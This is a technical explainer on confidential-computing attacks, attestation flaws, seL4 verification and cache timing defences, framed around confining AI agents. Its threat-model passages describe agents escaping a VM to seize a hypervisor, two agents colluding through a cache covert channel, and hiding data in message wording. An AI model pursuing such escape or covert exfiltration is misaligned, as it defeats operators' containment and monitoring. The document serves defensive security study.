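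BadRAM and Battering RAM both rely on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An ownership table can protect one of the addresses while the attacker uses the other. In BadRAM, a false entry in the memory module's configuration chip creates the aliases (heise online, *BadRAM*). The fix is to search for aliases when the machine starts (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). Intel already had this check, and AMD added its own, which a remote customer can confirm through attestation.

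Battering RAM bypasses that fix because its aliases appear only after the search has finished. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack exposes a weakness in the underlying hardware design.

WireTap's interposer records ciphertext without changing anything in memory. The attack works because the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext. According to Intel (2025), the researchers built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to data with few possible values. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that they used the attack to extract cryptographic keys from SGX.

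Both interposers worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory, while the latest confidential servers use DDR5. A few weeks later, at the end of October 2025, the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which applies the same idea to DDR5. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a set-up assembled with tweezers and simple soldering irons from second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes, and the attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel.

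DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, is the first active attack to work on DDR5. Its interposer drops selected writes, so the memory keeps its old contents. These still decrypt correctly, so neither the VM nor the encryption engine detects the missing writes. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) reports that the interposer takes minutes to install and that everything afterwards happens in software. The interposer also runs at DDR5's full speed, whereas TEE.fail has to slow the memory down, which makes TEE.fail easier to detect. The $159 figure excludes development and assembly costs, but the team has published its designs, so the next attacker can skip most of the development.

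### How attackers stole keys and forged reports

TEE.fail and DDRop both defeat attestation on Intel processors, in different ways.

TEE.fail extracts the secret key that an Intel-signed enclave uses to certify the machine. SGX and TDX attestation both depend on this one enclave. To sign something, the enclave processes a secret number in small pieces, and each piece selects one of a few values in memory. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, an observer can tell which value was selected. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key after observing one signing operation, on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date.

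They could use that key to sign a report about any software on any computer, including one with no TEE. They could also pass off the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. In one test, a web front end for a language model passed Nvidia's confidential computing checks while running without protection. An operator who sends an agent's prompts to a "confidential" model service could be deceived in the same way.

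The results on AMD were narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding switched on. These keys belonged to the program in the VM and did not include the processor's attestation key.

In DDRop's attack on TDX, the attestation report has a genuine signature but describes the wrong software. When Intel's TDX module creates a secure page table, it first writes empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, entries that the attacker prepared earlier stay in place, and the attacker's own confidential VM can access any physical address. The attacker then replaces that VM's recorded measurement with a trusted VM's. The processor signs the false measurement, and a customer who checks it may send passwords to a VM with a backdoor.

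TDX's optional integrity mode doesn't prevent this forgery, because all the data is encrypted with the attacker's own key. It does help against DDRop's other attacks. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers could read a victim VM's memory and switch the VM into debug mode only under TDX's default setting. Operators who can choose should therefore turn on integrity mode, even though it leaves attestation open to DDRop.

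No software update can add the missing guarantees. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update to the processor's internal code cannot change the memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic, and notes that Intel discontinued the original SGX on consumer processors partly because of its performance. De Meulemeester and Wilke suggest building memory into the processor package, which would leave no exposed wires but limit the memory's size and make upgrades difficult.

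### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both say that their products don't promise protection against these attacks. Intel's response to WireTap and Battering RAM states that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it will not assign the attacks an entry in the public vulnerability list. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

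AMD does not apply this rule strictly. Besides the check for BadRAM, it released firmware in December 2025 against another attack that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the update "defense-in-depth" and says the attack was outside the threat model. The company seems willing to defend against physical attacks when it can do so in firmware.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", whose staff have physical access to the server. They say an attacker could get such access through an insider such as a technician or contractor, by tampering with the hardware in transit, or through a government or police order.

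Asad and colleagues defend the vendors' position by separating two roles. The same company usually houses the server and runs its hypervisor, and customers are supposed to trust it only in the first role. There is a reasonable case for this distinction. A remote attacker can take over a hypervisor and reach thousands of machines, while using an interposer requires physical access to each one. A large cloud provider with locked server rooms can guard against physical attacks much more easily than remote ones.

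The argument doesn't cover a customer whose adversary is the provider or a government that can compel the provider. It also assumes that a physical attack affects only the machine under attack, but TEE.fail shows that this is wrong. A key extracted from one privately owned server can sign attestation reports for software running anywhere, so a customer who accepts any genuine Intel processor is exposed even if every large cloud provider guards its machines perfectly. Some blockchain networks are exposed in this way because they let anyone with a valid report join.

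Customers can reduce this second risk by checking where a processor is as well as whether it is genuine. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify a machine's location and lists that admit only specific processors in secure buildings. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which machines' certificates belong to them. A key stolen from an unlisted machine is then useless. The customer still has to trust whoever guards the listed machines, so much of the trust that encryption was supposed to make unnecessary is still needed.

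### What encryption does for an agent's operator

Memory encryption does little to confine an agent. The hardware decrypts everything the agent's VM reads from its own private memory, so a prompt-injected agent can read passwords there like any other program in the VM. Encryption helps with containment mainly when another protection fails, such as the page tables that keep VMs apart.

Memory encryption makes it harder for the host to steal the agent's secrets, which may include passwords, access keys for online services, customers' records and its whole conversation with the model. To copy these from a confidential VM's memory, someone who has taken over the hypervisor would also need a flaw in the TEE or an interposer in that particular machine.

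Memory encryption also makes the agent harder for the operator to monitor. The host can normally search a VM's memory for malicious code or save a copy after an incident, but a copy of a confidential VM's private memory contains only ciphertext. Asad and colleagues note that the hypervisor can still see when the VM stops and which event stopped it, although the VM's register contents are encrypted too. This might show that an agent is unusually busy, but it reveals little about what the agent is doing. Investigators therefore have to rely on logs that the operator set up before the agent started. These logs must be sent out of the VM promptly, because an agent that takes over the guest kernel can alter any that are still inside.

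Operators who run agents on their own hardware and trust the host can largely avoid this drawback by using AMD's older Secure Memory Encryption, which uses one key for the whole machine. It protects the data on a stolen memory module, but the host can still read all memory, including the agent's. On a rented server, SEV-SNP allows a small monitoring program to run inside the confidential VM at a higher privilege level than the guest kernel. The monitor can inspect the agent's memory without exposing it to the host, but an agent that finds a flaw in the monitor can take over the whole VM.

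## Measured boot and remote attestation

Each time a machine starts, software has to load the right kernel, switch on the IOMMU and fill in the ownership table. A customer who rents the machine can't watch this happen. Measured boot records the software that ran, and remote attestation lets the customer check that record before sending the machine any secrets.

### The chain and the extend rule

The chain begins with a root of trust, which is hardware or fixed code that everyone has to trust because nothing runs before it to check it. On AMD servers this is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a security co-processor that also generates the keys for memory encryption. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe the boot sequence in *FABRICKED*. The PSP starts before the main processor cores, prepares the memory and then starts one core to run the UEFI, the motherboard's firmware. The UEFI configures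 most of the remaining hardware and starts the bootloader, which loads the kernel.

With measured boot, each stage sends its hash of the next one to a register, usually in a security chip called a TPM. Software can't write a value of its choice to this register. It can only extend it:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is a cryptographic hash, and || joins two values end to end. To see how the rule works, replace the real hash with a toy one that divides a four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the hashes 41, 27 and 63, and the register starts at 00:

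1. The firmware's hash gives 0041, and the remainder is 41.
2. The bootloader's hash gives 4127, and the remainder is 53.
3. The kernel's hash gives 5363, and the remainder is 28.

A machine that starts the expected software always ends at 28. The table shows what happens if somebody alters the bootloader, or leaves all three components unchanged but switches off the IOMMU through an unmeasured setting.

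| What starts | After firmware | After bootloader | After kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected system | 41 | 53 | 28 |
| Altered bootloader, with the hash 85 | 41 | 14 | 08 |
| Expected components, IOMMU switched off | 41 | 53 | 28 |

The altered bootloader changes every later register value, and it can't undo the change because the firmware hashed the bootloader before running it. With the toy hash, it could still produce the expected value by extending the register with 11, since 1411 leaves a remainder of 53. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a value would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

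The measurements do not record the IOMMU setting. Measuring the settings as well fixes this. If the usual kernel command line has the hash 12 and the one that disables the IOMMU has the hash 70, a fourth step that measures the command line gives 96 for the first and 57 for the second. The chain's designer has to include every setting that matters, and the attacks on AMD described below used one that the chain left out.

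Secure boot refuses to start software without an approved signature, but it will usually accept an old signed kernel with known vulnerabilities unless someone has revoked it. Measured boot will start any software, but it records the hash of what it starts, including the old kernel.

### Keys that depend on the software

Small devices often have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, needs only a secret inside the chip and a way to hide it after use:

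1. At startup, fixed code in the chip combines the device secret with the hash of the first layer of software: s₁ = F(device secret, H(layer 1)). F is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from s₁.
2. The chip hides the device secret until the next restart, passes s₁ to layer 1 and starts it.
3. Layer 1 computes s₂ = F(s₁, H(layer 2)), erases s₁, and starts layer 2 with s₂.

Each layer can make a signing key from its secret, and the layer before it issues a certificate for that key. If somebody changes layer 1, every later secret changes. The altered system then can't sign as the original or decrypt files that the original encrypted. An attacker who takes over one layer while it still holds its secret can compute the secrets of later layers, but not those of earlier ones. Legitimate updates also change the keys, so the owner needs a way to move encrypted data to the new keys.

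AMD uses a related method for SEV-SNP. The key that signs a chip's reports depends on a secret in the chip and on the version numbers of its firmware, so a PSP with old firmware can't sign as though it were up to date.

### Reports from a confidential VM

A confidential VM needs its own chain, because its owner isn't supposed to trust the host's firmware or hypervisor. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains AMD's version. When the hypervisor creates the VM, the PSP hashes the contents and layout of the VM's initial memory to produce the launch measurement. The PSP stores this measurement with the guest policy, a set of options that the owner fixes at launch. One option allows debugging, which lets the hypervisor ask the PSP to decrypt the VM's memory, so an owner normally wants it off.

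Much of the software in a VM loads after launch, and runtime measurements can cover it. Intel TDX and Arm CCA each give a VM four registers that it can extend as it starts more programs. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so its users typically run a software TPM inside the VM. For an AI agent, runtime measurements could cover the agent's program, its list of tools and its standing instructions. They are much less useful for code the agent writes or downloads while it works, because nobody can know the correct hashes in advance.

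A customer, called the verifier here, checks a VM like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, the nonce, and sends it to the VM.
2. The VM asks the hardware for a report and passes on the nonce.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements, the policy, the firmware versions and the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the contents with its reference values, the measurements it is willing to accept.
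5. If everything matches, the verifier sends the VM its secrets.

The report passes only if:

signature valid, nonce = the one sent, measurement ∈ reference values, versions ≥ minimum, debugging off

Without the nonce, an attacker could save a good report and present it again after changing the software. Step 5 enforces the result of the check. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, advises tying the decryption of sensitive data cryptographically to attestation. An altered VM then never gets the decryption key, whereas a logged warning is easy to ignore.

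Reference values are probably the hardest part to manage. Ideally the verifier builds the software from source and gets the same bytes as the supplier. Every update creates a new value, and a verifier who never removes the old ones will keep accepting kernels with known flaws.

Even when the measurements match the expected values, that doesn't rule out bugs in the software or an agent that took over the guest kernel after launch. The customer also has to trust the signing keys, which TEE.fail extracted, and the memory that holds the measurements, which De Meulemeester and colleagues manipulated with DDRop.

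### seL4's place in the chain

seL4's proofs apply to particular code, and attestation can show a remote customer that a machine has loaded that code. The kernel doesn't measure itself. The bootloader or another earlier stage has to hash seL4's image, and the verifier needs a reference value for a verified configuration. If the operator rebuilds the kernel with one different option, the hash changes, which is useful because the proofs may no longer hold either.

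The proofs don't cover seL4's boot code, which has to put the kernel into a correct starting state. The seL4 Foundation once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to the executable specification, not the C code. A measurement of the image includes the boot code, so nobody can replace it unnoticed. But if the boot code contains a bug, the hash will still match the expected value, and the kernel will start in a state that the proofs don't describe.

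#### From a system description to capabilities

Once the kernel is running, a system built with Microkit creates its protection domains and gives each one its capabilities, starting from a short description that the developer writes. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) lists the four things this description can contain: protection domains, memory regions, channels for signals between two protection domains, and calls from one protection domain to a function in another.

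Take an agent in a Linux VM, a filter that checks its requests, and a network driver. The description would give the agent and the filter one shared memory region and a channel, and do the same for the filter and the driver. The agent and the driver would share nothing. The rest is automatic:

1. The Microkit tool works out which kernel objects the system needs, such as page tables, frames and threads.
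2. It produces a list in CapDL, a notation that states which capabilities each protection domain holds. The agent's entries cover its own memory, the region it shares with the filter and the channel to the filter. Nothing in them leads to the driver.
3. The tool packs the kernel, the programs and the set-up information into one image for the bootloader.
4. After the kernel starts, a privileged program called the initialiser creates the objects and hands out the capabilities.

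Microkit fixes the components and their connections when the developer builds the system, so a single hash of the image covers the agent's permissions as well as the kernel. If an operator gave the agent direct access to the driver, the measurement would change. Fixing the components also makes the system less flexible, and Weibel and colleagues consider Microkit unsuitable for desktops and cloud hosting, where users start new programs all the time.

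#### How much of the set-up is verified

A mistake in any of these steps could give an agent a capability the developer never intended, and even a correct kernel would then enforce the wrong rules. The proofs cover only some of these steps.

| Step | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| Turning the description into a capability list | Verified mapping, 2024 |
| Loading the image | None |
| seL4's boot code | None for the current C code |
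| Handing out the capabilities | Complete on 32-bit Arm, under way on 64-bit Arm |
| Microkit's library and monitor | Functional correctness, 2024, with limits on the configuration |

Every protection domain talks to the kernel through the Microkit library, which has only about 300 lines of C. Microkit's monitor is a small program that handles faults in the protection domains. Weibel and colleagues argue that both need proofs because an error in Microkit would invalidate any proof about a program built on it.

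The Microkit verification used automatic solvers, whereas the seL4 team wrote its proofs by hand. People with little training in verification can rerun the solvers after each code change, which matters because Microkit changes much faster than the kernel. The solvers worked partly because Microkit runs the functions in each protection domain one at a time, which removes most of the difficulties of concurrent code.

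As of June 2024, these pieces did not form a single proof from description to running system. Weibel and colleagues list several limits, including a kernel without MCS, a 32-bit architecture, and a gap in the proof where the specification is transcribed from Haskell into the solvers' own language. Several initialisers can use the capability list, but only one is verified, so a developer has to choose that one to benefit from its proof. The 2024 work also predates the IOMMU support that Microkit gained in August 2026. An operator who wants to run an agent's Linux VM on 64-bit Arm with an IOMMU therefore can't yet rely on proofs for the whole set-up, though a capability list is short enough for a person to check.

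### Attacks on AMD's security co-processor

In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks on SEV-SNP that caused the PSP to issue attestation reports for VMs that were no longer protected. None of the attacks required stealing a key or altering the PSP's firmware.

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and connects them, along with memory and devices, through a network called the Infinity Fabric. The PSP depends on this fabric to deliver its writes to memory. On its website, XCA, the team traces these attacks to a mismatch in the design. The firmware and hypervisor traditionally configured the fabric because they were trusted. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted, but they could still change some of the fabric's settings.

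In Fabricked, those settings stopped the PSP's start-up writes from reaching the ownership table. The table kept the contents the hypervisor had chosen, and the start-up procedure finished without an error.

This undermines attestation because the PSP keeps each VM's launch measurement and policy in a page of ordinary memory. The PSP encrypts the page, but only the ownership table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. Schlüter and colleagues gave an altered VM the measurement of a harmless one, and the PSP signed it. They also turned on debugging in a VM that had already passed attestation, which took 1.59 milliseconds on average and gave the hypervisor access to all the VM's memory. That VM's report was true when the PSP signed it, so a customer who checks only once cannot detect the change.

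The other three attacks reached similar results by different routes:

- BreakFAST made the PSP a confused deputy. The hypervisor can ask the PSP for routine services, and the PSP carries them out with the highest privilege on the chip. Giersfeld and colleagues used this to switch off SEV-SNP's checks in the IOMMU, so devices under the hypervisor's control could read and change confidential VMs.
- Staleus redirected nothing. It used the system setting that makes the PSP read old data from memory, and according to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the hypervisor could then forge a VM's policy.
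- Mior went back to the ownership table. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a device took the place of memory during start-up. The team believes that the PSP reads its values back to check them, The Hacker News reports, and the device could return the right ones.

The table gives the access that each attack requires. None of them involves opening the server or connecting equipment to its memory.

| Attack | What failed | Control the attacker needs | Confirmed on | AMD's fix for server makers |
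|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Set-up of the ownership table | Hypervisor and UEFI | Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | The IOMMU's protection of confidential VMs | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | A consistent view of memory | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Set-up of the ownership table | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device | Zen 5 | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 |

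Zen 4 and Zen 5 are the two newest generations that the team tested. Older processors may be vulnerable too. AMD's description of Fabricked mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes includes the Zen 3 and Zen 4 series. The Mior team suspects that both older generations are affected but had no suitable machine to test. Customers were protected later than the dates in the table, because each server maker has to turn AMD's firmware into an update and each operator has to install it.

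An agent confined to a VM can't reach these settings. But if it escaped and took over the hypervisor, it would have all the access that BreakFAST and Staleus need, and on an unpatched server it could then read other customers' confidential VMs.

#### How serious the flaws are

AMD scores Staleus at 4.0 out of 10 and says that exploiting it depends on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde (2026) report in *STALEUS* that every attempt succeeded. AMD's bulletin mainly describes lost updates and corrupted data, while the researchers enabled debugging, injected code into a VM and biased its random number generator. AMD's score looks too low for anyone who uses confidential VMs, because severity scores fall when an attack requires administrator rights on the host, and SEV-SNP is designed to protect VMs from that administrator.

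BreakFAST involved two flaws, and AMD (2026) gives one of them a severity score of 8.5 because it might let an attacker run code on the PSP. That would be worse than forging one VM's record, since the PSP holds the keys on which every VM's record depends.

Customers can check for some of the fixes remotely. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum version numbers that an attestation report should contain if the machine has the Fabricked fix, and a verifier can reject anything lower. AMD's bulletin on BreakFAST also listed minimum values until AMD removed them on 24 September 2026. Customers now have no published number to check for the BreakFAST fix and have to trust the operator that it is installed.

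#### What a chain of hashes leaves out

The fabric's settings played the same part in these attacks as the IOMMU setting in the toy example. A VM's report covers the image that the VM started with and the firmware that the PSP was running. None of the hashes cover whether the PSP's writes arrived, so a failed initialisation produces the same values as a successful one. Because a measurement records only what the machine loaded, someone still has to make sure that the loaded code did its job.

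Mior shows that having the PSP check its own writes isn't enough when the checks travel over the same misdirected path. Schlüter and colleagues suggest two stronger remedies for Fabricked. The PSP could lock the fabric's settings before it begins, then work out again which addresses lead to memory. Or the hardware could always send the PSP's memory traffic to memory, whatever the device settings are, though the researchers can't tell whether this would require a new generation of processors.

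Fixing flaws one at a time has worked poorly for the set-up of the ownership table. *RMPocalypse* (2025), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, also broke it on every generation of processor that supports SEV-SNP. Counting Fabricked and Mior, it has failed in three different ways in little more than a year. XCA argues that the fabric's configuration is too complex for exhaustive testing or formal verification at scale, and calls for redesigning the connections inside the chip.

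Much less is known about Intel and Arm. Intel doesn't trust the UEFI either, and uses signed code on the main processor to check how the UEFI has configured the machine. Schlüter and colleagues gave up on testing this because Intel has not documented it. They cite a security review in which Google found no weakness but also complained about the missing documentation. Staleus doesn't apply to TDX or Arm CCA, since neither relies on a co-processor like the PSP.

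### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

Even a truthful attestation report is of little use if it comes from a different machine than the one receiving the customer's data. TLS, the protocol that protects most internet connections, normally identifies a server with a certificate that links its key to its name. Attested TLS adds attestation to the protocol, but Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that two versions, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a, send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server is running but not which server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server.

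By relaying another machine's attestation report, an attacker could steal customer records that an agent sends to a "confidential" model service. The agent's program would check a genuine report from an uncompromised machine, then encrypt the records for the attacker's machine. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the uncompromised machine and pass the fresh report back.

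Designers have tried to solve the problem by binding the report to the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways to do this during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a TLS connection. Some include the client's nonce in the report, some the server's public key, and some a combination of values. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a tool that searches automatically for attacks on a protocol, and found that none prevents diversion. The attacks don't require physical access.

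Sardar and colleagues report that several products used the vulnerable methods, including Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta service as the Private Processing system for WhatsApp. The main entry in the public vulnerability list has a severity score of 7.5. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for Fabricked, Staleus and BreakFAST, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky, because they list 4.2 for the BreakFAST flaw that AMD scores at 8.5. Their argument doesn't depend on the ranking, though, because diverting a connection bypasses even a TEE with no flaws.

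The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived a shared implementation after declaring it vulnerable, and a day later the people behind the main draft standard withdrew it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, now has a working group called SEAT for attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis written into its charter. Sardar campaigned for the group and is not neutral, but formal analysis is worth requiring because it can find such attacks before anyone ships a product.

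Sardar and colleagues say that the handshake part of the draft that replaced the withdrawn one is still open to diversion, because the report contains no secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The new draft also allows attestation after the handshake, when such a secret exists, and they think this part may work. Their document is itself a draft by the people who found the flaw, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Until there is a standard, a cautious operator would require an ordinary certificate as well as a report, and would have the agent's program attest the server again over the finished connection before sending anything sensitive.

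## Leaks through timing and shared processor state

A VM with correct page tables, encrypted memory and a truthful attestation report may still share a processor with programs its owner doesn't trust. How fast the processor runs one program depends partly on what another has just done, so differences in timing can carry information between them.

### How programs signal without shared memory

A processor can read data from its cache in a few nanoseconds, while a read from main memory may take a hundred. Caches are small, so when one program loads data, it often pushes out another program's. Suppose programs T and S share no memory but take turns on one core. S measures how long it takes to read its own data at the start of each turn. If the reads are slow, T has used that part of the cache in the meantime, so S has learned one bit about T.

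Other parts of the core can carry signals in the same way. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* names the TLB and the branch target buffer, which the processor uses to predict where a program will jump next. Programs running at the same time on different cores can also signal through contention, because when one uses the shared path to memory heavily, the other slows down.

Processors can also leak data when they predict which instructions a program will run next. The processor runs those instructions early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. Spectre attacks use this to make a program load secrets it would never normally access. Researchers disclosed the first of these attacks in 2018 and are still finding more. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports one that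 targets the compilers that browsers, language runtimes and operating system kernels use to turn programs into machine code as they run.

### Side channels and covert channels

In a side channel, a victim leaks information by accident, while in a covert channel, the sender leaks it on purpose and cooperates with the receiver. Both use the same hardware, but they need different defences. A victim's developer can rewrite the program to leak less, but whoever controls a covert sender has no reason to do so.

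Suppose one agent can read customer records but has no network connection, and a second agent on the same machine has one. If the two cooperate, the first could pass records to the second through the cache. The kernel's capability checks would still work correctly, and a network filter would detect only the second agent's traffic. The agent in Trail of Bits' experiment did consider the processor as a way out.

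Noise from other programs slows a covert channel but doesn't close it. If the sender transmits n bits a second and a fraction e of them arrive wrong, the most it can send reliably is:

rate = n × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If a channel sends 100 bits a second and one in ten is wrong, H(e) is about 0.47 and the rate is 53 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take five seconds to send, and 10 GB of records would take 48 years. Channels between programs on different cores can be much faster, but even a slow one is enough to leak passwords and keys.

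A covert channel also needs a receiver, so an operator can avoid much of the risk by not running an isolated agent on the same machine as programs with network access. If the agent itself is allowed to send messages to the outside, it can leak information more easily by hiding it in their wording.

### Why seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out timing

seL4's confidentiality theorem covers storage channels, which pass information through something that the system stores, but not timing. The proof's model of the hardware has no caches and doesn't record how long an instruction takes. A fast read and a slow read of the same value are the same event in this model, so the theorem can't distinguish them.

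Adding time to the model is difficult because processor manufacturers promise very little about timing. Sison explains that the traditional hardware-software interface specifies what an instruction does but not how long it takes. The kernel's developers would need new guarantees from the hardware before they could prove anything about timing.

### Partition, flush and pad

Qian Ge, Heiser and colleagues proposed time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms that prevent one program from affecting another's timing. They built it into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors.

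#### Partition the large caches

A memory address determines which part of a cache can hold its data. The kernel can therefore control a program's share of the cache through the physical pages it gives the program. Pages that compete for the same part of the cache have the same colour, and the number of colours is:

colours = cache size / (ways × page size)

A cache's ways are the places where it can store a given piece of data. A simple 1 MiB cache with 16 ways and 4 KiB pages has 16 colours, and a page's colour is its number modulo 16. Physical page 700, for example, has colour 12. If the agent gets only pages of colours 0 to 3 and everything else gets pages of the other colours, the agent's data can't push other data out of this cache.

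Cache colouring suits seL4 well because the kernel keeps a program's page tables and thread records in that program's own memory, so they have the same colours as the program. The kernel still has some data that all programs share, which it must clear from the cache at each switch.

Colouring ties a program's share of the cache to its share of memory. On a machine with 64 GiB, an agent with four of the 16 colours can use at most 16 GiB. If it needs 32 GiB, it must also get half the cache. Programs with different colours also can't share data efficiently, and copying it between colours takes time.

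#### Flush the state inside the core

The TLB, the branch predictors and the smallest caches can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to clear them whenever it switches between groups of programs. The next group then starts with empty caches and runs slowly at first.

#### Pad the switch

The time needed to clear a cache depends on how much the last program wrote to it, so the clearing itself leaks information. The kernel prevents this by always waiting for the longest time the switch could take, W:

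start of S's turn = scheduled end of T's turn + W

If a switch takes between 20 and 60 microseconds, the kernel could set W to 80 microseconds to leave a margin. That would take up 0.8% of the processor's time with turns of about 10 milliseconds, and about 8% with turns of 1 millisecond. Time protection therefore has the least overhead for programs that can tolerate long turns, which probably include most agents, since they spend much of their time waiting for a model's output.

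### A new contract with the hardware

Ge's tests showed that time protection works where the hardware supports it, but neither x86 nor Arm fully supported it. The group therefore called for a new hardware-software contract that lets the kernel partition or reset every part of the processor that affects timing. Cheshire, an open RISC-V design from ETH Zurich, now has the missing features, according to Sison, who works in Heiser's group and helped develop the requirements.

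| Part of the system | Problem on the x86 and Arm processors tested | Cheshire's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Large caches | Colours have a fixed size and position | Partitions of adjustable size, which the kernel can flush one at a time |
| Smallest caches | x86 can't flush them without flushing every other cache too | One instruction clears all state inside the core |
| Other state inside the core | The kernel can't flush many parts, and can't switch some of them off | The same instruction |
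| Length of a switch | No hardware support for waiting until a set time, though waiting in software worked | The same instruction also waits |

Where a processor has no flush instruction, the kernel can try to push old data out of a cache by loading other data in its place. Ge used this method in places, but Sison's team found it infeasible to verify without an exact description of how each cache chooses what to replace. Manufacturers are unlikely to publish that description, and a flush instruction would be a smaller request.

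Flushing and padding happen only when the kernel switches between programs, so they can't stop two programs on different cores from competing for memory bandwidth. An operator who wants the full benefit of time protection has to keep the agent and any possible receiver from running at the same time.

### The proof in 2026

The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is unfinished. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (June 2026), Sison reported that his team was still working on the proof for the abstract specification. The next step is to extend it to the C code.

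The proof has to show that the kernel, when it works for one group of programs, never touches memory that belongs to another, because even a read leaves a trace in the cache. For a group d:

addresses the kernel touches for d ⊆ addresses that belong to d

The team first tried to record every address as the specification touched it. Even after some repairs, this change broke existing proofs in more than 685 places. The C code also touches addresses that don't exist in the more abstract specification, so a proof about the specification would not automatically apply to the C code.

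The team now plans to prove a general rule that kernel objects in a group never refer to anything outside a fixed set of addresses, and then use it to show that the C code stays within bounds.

Even a finished proof would at first cover only groups that don't communicate at all. An agent has to communicate with at least a filter or a tool, so the team is also developing communication that lets information flow in only one direction. This work targets RISC-V, where seL4's verified configurations can't run VMs, so proved time protection is still some way off for an agent that needs Linux in a VM.

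### What leaked from confidential VMs

seL4's time protection is meant to keep programs from spying on each other. A confidential VM needs protection from the host as well, and the host decides when the VM runs and what runs beside it. Three attacks published in 2026 show how much a malicious host can do with this control.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues exposed what users typed into a language model inside an Intel TDX VM. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into words or parts of words and looks each one up in a table, so the text determines which parts of the table the tokenizer reads. The researchers observed these reads from the host, through cache timing and through the interface that hypervisors use to manage the VM's pages. From a single recording, they reconstructed prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2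 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

The attack works without decrypting memory. A confidential GPU doesn't help because the tokenizer runs on the main processor. The attacker must first find the table in memory, but *OTRO* (2026), a proposal for a safer tokenizer, points out that the table stays in place until the program restarts. One search is therefore enough for every prompt before then. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel and AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

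On AMD processors, the SKYFALL attack exposed the contents of a VM's registers. These processors use a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache its data is. Different addresses can have the same hash, and *SKYFALL* traces the leak to collisions between ordinary program addresses and physical or internal ones. The Hacker News reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM. They had altered the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could interrupt the VM repeatedly until it caught the key in the registers. That is plausible but harder than what they demonstrated.

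The StackWarp attack let the host change what a VM did. It depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two programs at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found an undocumented setting that the two programs share. By switching it, the host could shift the stack pointer of a VM running on the same core. Programs use this pointer to find their local data and where to return after each function, so a shift can make a program skip a check or use the wrong value. The researchers recovered a private RSA key, logged in without the right password and gained full control of the guest kernel.

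| Attack | What failed | Control the attacker needs | Fix or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Confidentiality of prompts on Intel TDX | Host kernel and hypervisor | Intel leaves it to software inside the VM |
| SKYFALL | Confidentiality of registers on AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November 2026 |
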